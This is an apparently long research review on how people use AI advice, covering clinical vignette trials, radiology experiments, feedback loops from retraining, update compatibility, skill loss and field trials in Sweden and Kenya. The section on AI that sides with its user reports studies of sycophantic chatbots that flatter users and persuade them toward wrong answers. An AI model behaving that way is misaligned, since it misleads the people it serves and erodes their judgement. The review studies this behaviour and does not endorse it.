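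The rating is the average confidence of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, according to the trial's protocol (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025). An average can hide a useful disagreement. If two models give a recommendation 90% confidence and the third detects the error and gives it 30%, the doctor sees 70%.

The light would be most misleading when all three models make the same mistake, which is a risk because one of them gave the advice and the others may have been trained on similar text. The rating probably performed better in the trial than it would in a clinic, because people had inserted the errors. GPT-5.1 may easily detect a mistake it would never have made, but it might well give high confidence to its own misdiagnosis. The trial is therefore better evidence that doctors respond to a warning than that this warning would catch an AI's own errors.

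The benchmark figure could also mislead, since it measures ChatGPT's accuracy on other questions. In this trial, half the recommendations contained serious errors, so any figure above 50% would have encouraged too much trust. The doctors received both additions together, so it is impossible to tell how much each one helped.

### Who goes first

Both of Qazi's trials gave every doctor access to AI advice, so they can't show whether doctors would have done better without it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) compared US doctors who had GPT-4 with those who had only conventional resources, 50 doctors in all, in late 2023. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance (confidence interval −4 to 8 points). GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

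This result became a well-known example of people wasting good advice, but the comparison wasn't quite even. The researchers had refined their instructions to the chatbot over several attempts, while the doctors had to write their own. More than a quarter of the doctors had used such a tool at most once. Goh and colleagues suggest that training doctors to write instructions, or building good ones into the software, might help.

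Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested the second idea on the same six vignettes. They set up a version of GPT-4 that analysed each case, compared its analysis with the doctor's, and criticised both. They randomly assigned 70 US doctors to see the AI's analysis either before or after giving their own.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
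| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Whether doctors saw the AI's analysis before or after thinking through the case themselves made no clear difference to the overall score (3.0 points in favour of AI first, −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). This is some evidence against the common advice to make people think before they see the AI's suggestion.

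Neither group outperformed the AI alone, so both showed augmentation without synergy. The 75% comes from the doctor-first group's answers before they saw the AI's, so some of that group's improvement may have come from looking at the case a second time. Everett and colleagues attribute their trial's better results than Goh's to its design. That may be right, but doctors were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, and only 8% of Everett's participants were new to generative AI, compared with 32% of Goh's.

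Seeing the AI's analysis also made some answers worse. In the doctor-first group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Eleven of those drops were by one point out of four, but one point can be the difference between ordering the right test and the wrong one.

### What planted errors leave out

The lack of an unaided group in Qazi's trials matters because AI advice can bring a large benefit overall even if each error causes a large loss, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the doctors in the first trial would have scored 75% without AI, as the American doctors did. They scored about 85% with good recommendations and perhaps 28 points less with a bad one. The AI would then do more harm than good only if more than about 36% of its recommendations were bad (10 / 28). In the trial, 50% were bad. The 36% is only an illustration, because the figures come from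 different doctors and different cases.

Planting errors in half the recommendations may also make doctors more suspicious, since a doctor who sees three serious mistakes in an hour has more reason to distrust the advice than one who sees a mistake every few months. This could lead the trials to underestimate how often busy doctors would accept a rare error.

The errors also differ, because a researcher can put a mistake into an ordinary case that most doctors could diagnose, while an AI's own mistakes probably fall more often on unusual cases, where doctors struggle too.

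Vignettes leave out much of a doctor's job, because someone has already asked the questions, examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. Everett and colleagues add that the format may favour AI, which often learns from text containing similar cases. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors instead received suggestions while they were still talking to a simulated patient. A wrong suggestion at that point could affect which question the doctor asks next, an effect vignettes can't reproduce.

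Vignettes also don't show how often doctors copy an AI in practice. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, a classifier could hardly tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't.

### Why people accept wrong answers

One reason is anchoring, in which people's judgement shifts towards the first answer they see. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

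| Radiologists' experience | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the right rating less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The design can't separate anchoring from trust built up over the first 10 mammograms. The test was also severe, because few products would be right 10 times in a row and then wrong 30% of the time.

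AI can also anchor on people's answers. Everett and colleagues checked 29 cases from each workflow. The AI's list of possible diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 3% of cases when the AI had worked from the vignette alone, and in 48% when the doctor had pasted in their own answers first. Telling the model to disregard those answers didn't always work. A doctor may take the AI's agreement as confirmation, even though the AI is partly repeating what the doctor told it.

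Fluent, confident text is a second possible reason. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls its influence plausible but found no study that tested it directly. The closest evidence is in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, discussed five with an adviser and then answered those five again. The researchers had told the chatbots which answer to argue for.

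Conversations with a chatbot were much more persuasive than a bare statement that "the correct answer is A". Fluency could explain this, but the conversations also contained arguments, some of which may have been good reasons to be persuaded. Flattery, which is a worse reason, was the tactic most strongly associated with successful persuasion.

Jones and colleagues also found no sign that people worked out which chatbots to believe when nobody told them the right answers. A chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

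A third reason is that accepting an answer takes less effort than working it out. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more often when its output is harder to check. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for the extreme form of this deference, in which people adopt the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

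The experiments used questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions, and two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot that gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one.

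People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of questions correctly. People with access to it answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened it on roughly half the questions, and when they opened it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 80% of the time.

The 80% figure overstates the harm, because many of these people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. On questions where the chatbot was wrong, accuracy fell by 14 percentage points, and people opened the chatbot on 53% of those questions. If the people who opened it would otherwise have done as well as everyone else, it made them miss a question they would have got right in about 27 of every 100 consultations. That is still a lot, but it is about a third of the 80%.

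It is also unclear how much of this came from people saving effort. Someone who reads the chatbot's explanation carefully and finds it convincing counts as having surrendered, just like someone who copies the answer without reading. In a second experiment, a 30-second limit per question didn't make people follow wrong answers more often (72%, compared with 75% without a limit). If people were simply saving effort, the limit should have increased this rate, although opening the chatbot also takes time.

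In a third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for right answers and told them after each question whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among the other participants. They also did better on the one question they had to answer without the chatbot, with 64% getting it right compared with 42% of the others. On questions where the chatbot was wrong, they got 46% right and the others 31%. Wrong advice was therefore associated with a drop in accuracy of about 19 points among those with payment and feedback and 12 points among those without. Participants with payment and feedback were trying harder, but their higher rejection rate overstates how much this protected them from bad advice.

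Misplaced confidence makes all this worse, because people who feel sure of an answer have little reason to check it. In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it, even though about half its answers were wrong. People who had received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. In Everett's trial, nearly all the doctors said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their own diagnoses.

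*The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people who used a chatbot to search for information. Those who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot's answer was correct and worse when it was incorrect. Making everyone more sceptical would therefore lead people to accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more correct ones.

### Why people reject right answers

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who see an algorithm make a mistake often stop using it, even if it is more accurate than they are. They called this algorithm aversion. For example, a claims handler who is right 70% of the time might stop using software that is right 80% of the time after it makes one embarrassing payment, and so make more mistakes overall.

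Other researchers have found the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. Jones and colleagues' participants showed this preference. In one experiment, chatbots persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. So people don't seem to dislike advice from machines in general, and it probably matters more whether they have just watched the machine fail.

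Under-reliance does more harm as AI improves. If software is right on 95 of 100 claims, a handler who rejects one in ten of its right answers loses 9 or 10 correct decisions, while catching all of its mistakes would gain only 5.

The most detailed evidence on under-reliance comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI's predictions were based only on the X-ray. Many of the conditions assessed have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

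The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it would give the patient with the condition the higher probability 85% of the time. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's judgement would have raised this to 88%.

Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. They also improved accuracy among radiologists who were unsure and reduced it among those who were confident. By contrast, seeing the clinical history reduced the average error by 4%.

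Agarwal and colleagues found that two mistakes together best explained these results. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the prediction as separate evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they were reading.

A simplified example shows how these mistakes interact. Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the chance of disease to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. The AI detects only the same shadow, so it also reports 70%. The right answer is still 70%. A radiologist who treats the AI's report as new evidence multiplies the odds, 7/3 × 7/3 ≈ 5.4, and gets 84%. One who also counts the report as new evidence but gives it half weight gets 7/3 × (7/3)^½ ≈ 3.6, or 78%.

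Here the radiologist who undervalues the AI ends up closer to the truth, because undervaluing it partly offsets the double counting. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, undervaluing the AI can't by itself make a radiologist do worse than they would without it, but double counting can. Simply telling radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make their judgements worse.

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, if nobody can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. Very few should go to a radiologist with AI assistance, which is how hospitals usually use such software. The calculation is based on experimental data and still needs to be tested in a trial. The AI was an image classifier published in 2019 that gave only probabilities. A current system that can describe what it detects in an image might make double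 counting easier to avoid.

### Explanations and answering first

Explanations could reduce both kinds of mistake by giving the reader something to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared different formats and found that explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped doctors find and correct the AI's errors. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes from other studies that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. The two meta-analyses described earlier also reached different conclusions about explanations.

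These findings may differ because some explanations are easier for readers to check against the evidence than others. A radiologist who reads that there is fluid at the base of the left lung can look at the image. A claims handler who reads that the weather records show no storm would have to open the records, and may instead accept the explanation because it sounds well informed. None of these studies tested this difference directly.

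Designers can also try to make people think before they accept an answer. *Thinking Twice* (2026) lists several ways, including making users decide before they see the AI's advice, delaying the advice, and giving it only on request.

Letting people choose whether to consult the AI has not been enough by itself to prevent overreliance. Participants in Qazi's trials and in Shaw and Nave's experiments had this choice, and those who consulted the AI still followed many of its mistakes.

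Answering before seeing the AI's advice doesn't reliably prevent mistakes in using it either. Jones and colleagues' participants committed to an answer before every conversation, but consistently wrong chatbots still changed many of their minds. The clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' datasets also answered first, and usually kept their wrong answers even when the AI was right. Writing down an answer may make people more reluctant to change it, whether it is right or wrong.

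Having doctors answer before they see the AI's advice also takes time, although not always much. In Everett's trial, the doctor-first workflow took about 11.5 minutes per case and the AI-first workflow about 10.5, a difference that could be chance. Among doctors who followed the instructions, the gap was 1.5 minutes. Designers could at least stop the AI from copying the doctor by giving it the case without the doctor's answer, then comparing the two analyses in a separate step.

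Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation would add more time in an office where people now read only the AI's summary. In the earlier example, the software was right on 80 of 100 claims and the team on 75. Suppose the handler instead has to read each file and decide first, and then rejects 10 of the software's wrong answers but also 12 of its right ones. The team now gets 78 right, still two fewer than the software alone. If reading each file takes six extra minutes, the office spends ten hours to get three more claims right. That is a poor use of time for small claims for spoiled food, but a hospital might gladly spend ten hours to get three more diagnoses right.

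## Experiments on feedback between people and AI

People who work with a biased AI can pick up its bias and apply it to cases where they haven't yet seen its answer. Glickman and Sharot (2024) demonstrated this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, in which people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy. Most experiments on advice treat each case separately, but a claims handler and a program may work through thousands of claims together. Over that time the handler can pick up the program's biases, and the developer may train the next version on the handler's decisions or ratings.

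### How a small bias grows

Glickman and Sharot first had 50 people judge whether each of 100 groups of 12 faces, shown for half a second, was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad. The researchers trained an image classifier on the 5,000 answers, then had 50 new people do the task, first alone and then with the classifier. In each round with the classifier, the new participants answered, saw the classifier's answer and could then change their own. The table counts only their first answer in each round.

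| | Answers of "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53% |
| AI trained on their answers | 65% |
| New people, working alone | 50% |
| New people with the AI, first 50 rounds | 51% |
| New people with the AI, last 50 rounds | 61% |

The bias didn't grow when people took the AI's place. Another group studied the first group's answers and then judged new faces, answering "more sad" 55% of the time. When 50 other people worked with that second group's answers, their rate of "more sad" answers hardly changed, from 50.6% to 51.5%.

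The difference came partly from the AI's stronger bias and partly from people's readiness to believe an AI. Participants changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI disagreed with them, but 11% when another person did. When the researchers passed the AI off as a person, "more sad" answers reached 55% in the last 50 rounds instead of 61%. They also reached 55% when the researchers passed people's answers off as an AI's.

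The AI exaggerated the bias because its training data was unreliable. The first group's answers were right only 63% of the time, and a classifier that can't predict such answers well can improve its score by giving the more common answer more often. Glickman and Sharot tested the extreme case by training a classifier on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad". It answered "more sad" every time. When they instead used correct labels but switched 3% of them to "more sad", the bias stayed at 3 points.

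The AI trained on people's answers was right on 66% of new groups, slightly more than the people it had learned from. Training had averaged out some of their random mistakes but magnified the mistake they shared. A company that trained software on its claims handlers' decisions and compared only accuracy would see an improvement, and could miss that the software refused far more claims of a certain type than the handlers ever had.

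An accurate AI can improve people's own judgement in the same way. In another experiment, participants estimated what share of moving dots were going to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by 25 percentage points on average raised their own estimates by about 2 points. An accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although both had influenced them equally. Asking staff whether a program has changed their judgement is therefore unlikely to reveal a bias they have learned from it.

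The experiment with faces covered only one round of the feedback loop, because nobody trained a second AI on the more biased answers. Glickman and Sharot also didn't test whether the bias lasted after people stopped working with the AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) looked for a similar effect outside the laboratory, among people who forecast real events. Before the release of ChatGPT, language models' biases across categories of question closely matched those of human forecasters, with a correlation of 0.87. If forecasters had then absorbed the models' biases, the match should have become closer, but the correlation fell to −0.28. The mix of questions may also have changed, so this is weak evidence against the loop.

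### Retraining on decisions the AI influenced

In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) model a company that can't afford to find out the right answers, so it repeatedly retrains its software on decisions that staff made with the help of the previous version. They assume that each new version copies those decisions perfectly, so it is better than the last if staff improved on the software's answers and worse if they made them worse.

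The handler in the earlier example rejected 10% of the software's right answers and 15% of its wrong ones, which reduced the number of right answers from 80 out of 100 to 75. A new version trained on those decisions would get 75 right. If the handler kept rejecting answers at the same rates, the team would then get about 71 right, and so would the next version. The company would not notice the decline, because it would check each version against the handler's decisions and find perfect agreement.

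The decline stops when the handler rejects as many wrong answers as right ones. With fixed rejection rates, that happens at

share right = w / (w + r),

where w is the share of wrong answers that the handler rejects and r is the share of right answers. Here it is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.10) = 60%, which is worse than the 70% the handler managed alone. A handler who rejected half of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones would instead bring the same software up to about 91%.

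A real handler would probably reject more answers as the software got worse, which could stop the decline sooner. When people's behaviour depends on the software's quality in this way, the loop may be able to settle at several levels of quality. The quality of the first version can then determine whether the company ends up at a good level or a poor one.

Sühr and colleagues estimated where the loop would settle on a puzzle with a known best answer. Participants had three minutes to choose which of 18 items to pack for the highest total value within a weight limit. The researchers analysed results from 1,289 people, some of whom saw a program's suggested solution. People without a suggestion averaged 90.9% of the best possible value.

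People using a program that reached 72% by itself got 89.4%, which was much better than the program but no better than people working without it. People using a program that reached 92% got 92.6%, an improvement that could be chance. Sühr and colleagues conclude that with retraining, performance would settle at about 92% from any starting point between 72% and 92%.

This is a good level, though barely above what people achieved alone. People sometimes submitted a worse solution than the program's, even though the screen showed the value of both. The loop would have settled at a higher level if they had always submitted the better one, but a claims office has no display showing which decision is better.

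The researchers never ran further rounds in which people worked with a program trained on earlier participants' solutions. All six programs had learned from the best solutions, and the 92% figure relies on the assumption of perfect copying. Glickman and Sharot's classifier didn't copy people perfectly, so real retraining could give better or worse results than this model predicts. Sühr and colleagues recommend checking decisions before training on them, for instance by having outside experts confirm a diagnosis or by following up patients.

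### AI that sides with its user

Developers also train AI systems on users' ratings. This could encourage sycophancy, an AI's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. If users give higher ratings to an AI that agrees with them, training on those ratings may make the next version agree even more.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people talk to an AI about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had set up the AI to either endorse or disapprove of what the person had done. People who talked to the endorsing AI rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its answers about 9% higher and were more inclined to use it again.

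Nobody knew who had been at fault in these conflicts, so some of those people may have been right to feel more confident. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in two experiments with invented conflicts, based on cases where an online community had judged the person to be in the wrong. But they always compared AI endorsement with AI disapproval, so they can't tell whether people would have judged better without AI.

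Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, got a more reassuring result in an experiment that included a group without AI. Their 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions made choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without the chatbot.

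Choices that are closer together aren't necessarily better, since people may have good reasons to want different things. But the chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann think it gave people enough useful information to outweigh its sycophancy. When they instructed it to be more sycophantic, most of the convergence disappeared, though people's choices still weren't clearly further apart than without AI.

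Agreement probably does more harm when someone needs evidence against their own idea. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 504 people tried to discover a hidden rule. Of those helped by an ordinary GPT chatbot, 5.9% succeeded, compared with 29.5% of those who got random examples. A person who suspects the rule is "rising even numbers", when it is really "any rising numbers", will never find the mistake by looking at more rising even numbers. An AI can therefore mislead people without flattery, just by giving examples that fit what they already believe. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) similarly found that a less sycophantic chatbot corrected more of novices' wrong beliefs.

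It is less clear whether ratings would make AI ever more sycophantic. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) measured how often one model, given different instructions, answered correctly while a simulated user pushed for a wrong answer. The model scored 81.9% when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions and 8.7% when told to agree as much as possible. In experiments with about 400 people, participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they didn't rate the more sycophantic versions any higher than the ordinary one.

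Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. These results suggest that training on ratings could favour an agreeable AI over a more accurate one, but wouldn't necessarily produce more and more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. None of these experiments tested the last step of the loop, which is training a model on the ratings it received.

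### When a better version makes the team worse

An update can make a team worse even if the new version is more accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned over a year to trust a program's predictions for elderly patients. The developer replaces the program, which was 95% accurate, with one that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these mistakes and keeps trusting the program.

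Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. For example, the old software might get 80 of 100 claims right but always be wrong on the 20 that involve holiday homes. The handler has learned to assess those 20 correctly by hand and to accept the software's answer on the rest.

| | Old version | Update A | Update B |
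|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 80 ordinary claims | 80 | 80 | 68 |
| Right on 20 holiday-home claims | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| Software's total | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| Compatibility score | | 80/80 = 1.00 | 68/80 = 0.85 |
| Team's total with the handler's old habits | 100 | 100 | 88 |

The software is equally accurate after either update, but with update B the team makes 12 fewer right decisions until the handler notices where the new errors are.

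Bansal and colleagues tested the effect in a game in which online workers and an AI checked boxes for defects. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting the AI's answer when it was right and lost 16 when it was wrong. They could also have the box checked perfectly, which earned nothing. At first the AI was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer would have earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn where the AI failed, for example on blue squares.

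After 75 of the 150 rounds, some workers got a version of the AI that was right 85% of the time. They earned more if it made no new kinds of error, but if it did, they earned less than workers whose AI had never changed, because they had to learn its weaknesses again. They did eventually adjust, but the game showed them the result of every decision and the AI's errors followed a simple rule. A handler who seldom hears which claims were wrong would probably take much longer to adjust.

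Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce compatible updates. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of programs to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, using 200 examples for the first version and 5,000 for the second. The second version was always better overall, but its compatibility score, the share of cases the first version got right that the second also got right, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Routine updates may be less disruptive, since few developers begin with only 200 examples.

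Developers can reduce the problem by training the new version with an extra penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right. Up to a point, this made the programs more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but making them highly compatible could reduce accuracy a lot. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) improved this trade-off on average by tailoring updates to individual users, though the benefit varied widely.

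An office could calculate the same score for a language model by running the old and new versions on past cases with known answers. It would need a separate score for each type of task, because a model that does dozens of jobs could score high overall and still fail at the one job a handler had learned to leave to it.

### Learning less with an AI's help

People who are new to a job may not learn the skills to check an AI's work if the AI does the work for them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two tasks with or without an AI assistant. The tasks used Trio, a Python library new to all the participants. The assistant could write the full solution if asked. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz about the library without AI.

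The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the available points, although Shen and Tamkin report 17%. The group wasn't significantly faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person supervising an AI programmer needs most.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI group into six styles of use.

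| Style of use | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly fix or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

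The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 33% on the quiz, and the 12 in the last three averaged 69%. Given the gap between the groups, the unaided group must have scored in the high 60s, so people who used the AI to understand the code seem to have scored no worse than people who worked without it. Typing the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to quiz scores.

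However, participants chose their own style, and only two or three people used some of the styles. Better or more curious programmers may have been more likely to ask for explanations and might have scored well anyway. Researchers would have to assign people to styles at random to find out whether a style protects learning.

Shen and Tamkin think the unaided group learned more because it had to solve more problems. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and participants had to understand how Trio works to fix some of those errors. Glickman and Sharot's participants, who became better at judging dots with an accurate AI, also had to try each case themselves before seeing its answer. This is another reason to have new claims handlers assess a file before they see the software's answer, even if doing so doesn't improve the decision on that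 claim.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments have repeatedly found that people perform better with AI, but that their ability to work without it afterwards stays the same or declines. The results vary considerably with how people use the AI. These experiments can measure learning only in small groups, while companies' usage data covers far more people but doesn't show what they have learned.

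Shen and Tamkin's study took about an hour, with the quiz straight after the tasks, so it can't show how much either group would remember a month later. It also tested people learning something new, rather than experienced doctors losing existing skills. The loss might be smaller in a real job, where a programmer who can't fix a fault has a strong reason to learn the library. It might also be larger, if someone who hands the work to AI on the first day understands too little to ask useful questions on the second.

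## Field trials in clinics, offices and software projects

In MASAI, a trial with about 106,000 women, Swedish radiologists who read mammograms with AI found 29% more breast cancers than radiologists who worked the usual way, and did 44% less reading. Trials like this one can show whether patterns from the laboratory hold up at work. Results from Kenyan clinics, a consulting firm, an advertising task and software projects are more mixed.

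### Breast screening in Sweden

MASAI compared AI-supported screening with standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan. The trial tested whether a clinic could drop the second reading for most women. The AI scored each scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists could also use the AI to help spot cancers.

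Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% saving. If this refers to the number of readings, each scan had 1.12 readings on average instead of 2, so about one scan in eight had a second reader.

The table combines the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) with detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

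| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear scan and the next screening. A clinic that drops second readings might miss more cancers, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20% in this rate. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial ruled out an increase that large. It did not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

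Sensitivity is the share of cancers found by screening, out of those and the interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. It rose mostly because radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. So most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 versus 89), but only longer follow-up can show how many women benefited.

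The way MASAI divided the work may explain much of its success. As in Fügener and colleagues' image experiment, software selected cases for more human attention. MASAI used version 1.7 of the program Transpara. In *Performance across different versions*, a version with the same number gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. If that also held in Sweden, about one in 21 of the scans with two readers showed cancer, compared with about one in 1,100 of the rest. The second radiologist's time went mainly to the scans most likely to show cancer. A radiologist still read every scan, so a low score alone couldn't clear anyone.

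In the AI group, the AI both sorted the scans and helped with detection, so the trial can't separate the two effects. Another study, ScreenTrustCAD, divided the work differently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the scan to a group discussion even if both had cleared it. This worked better than two radiologists alone and kept the AI from influencing their first judgement, but it didn't reduce their reading.

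MASAI had no group in which the AI worked alone. The closest comparison is *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, which tested an AI on old scans, including those of 1,254 women with breast cancer. With the cut-off set to match the first radiologist's specificity, the AI found 68.3% of the cancers and the radiologist 68.6%. The Swedish teams therefore probably did better than their software would have alone, although the two studies used scans from different women.

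### Error alerts in Kenyan clinics

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, staff do the work first and an AI checks it. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. As the officer fills in the patient's record, a tool called AI Consult, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, looks for mistakes. It shows green for no concerns, yellow for advice the officer can ignore, and red for a serious problem. The officer has to open a red alert but can then keep their original decision.

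Michigan Public (2026) reports that an officer named Njeri heard a whoosh in an infant's chest that could have been a sign of a heart defect. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and Njeri credits the tool with helping to catch something that would otherwise have been missed.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits after Penda randomly gave half its clinical officers an AI decision-support tool. Doctors who didn't know about the tool rated the records of 5,666 of these visits. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that treatment errors still occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool, compared with about 57% without it.

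These results come from the study's last seven weeks. The benefit was smaller in the first month, when officers had received training but little other encouragement.

| Reduction in errors | First month | Last seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

At the start, officers with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, no better than colleagues whose software recorded alerts without showing them. Penda then appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached officers individually and told them how their rate of unresolved alerts ranked against others'. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

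Korom and colleagues see this as evidence for actively managing the rollout. That is plausible, but Penda also improved the software during the first month. Alerts had been arriving too late to be useful, and engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. Nobody randomly assigned the coaching, and the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from coaching.

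Other design choices probably helped. An earlier version gave feedback only when officers asked for it, which they did in about 60% of visits. Penda also considered checking the record when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. OpenAI paid for the study, helped to write it and selected the doctors who rated the records. Two doctors rating the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. The doctors judged visits from the officers' notes, so fuller notes could look like better care. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

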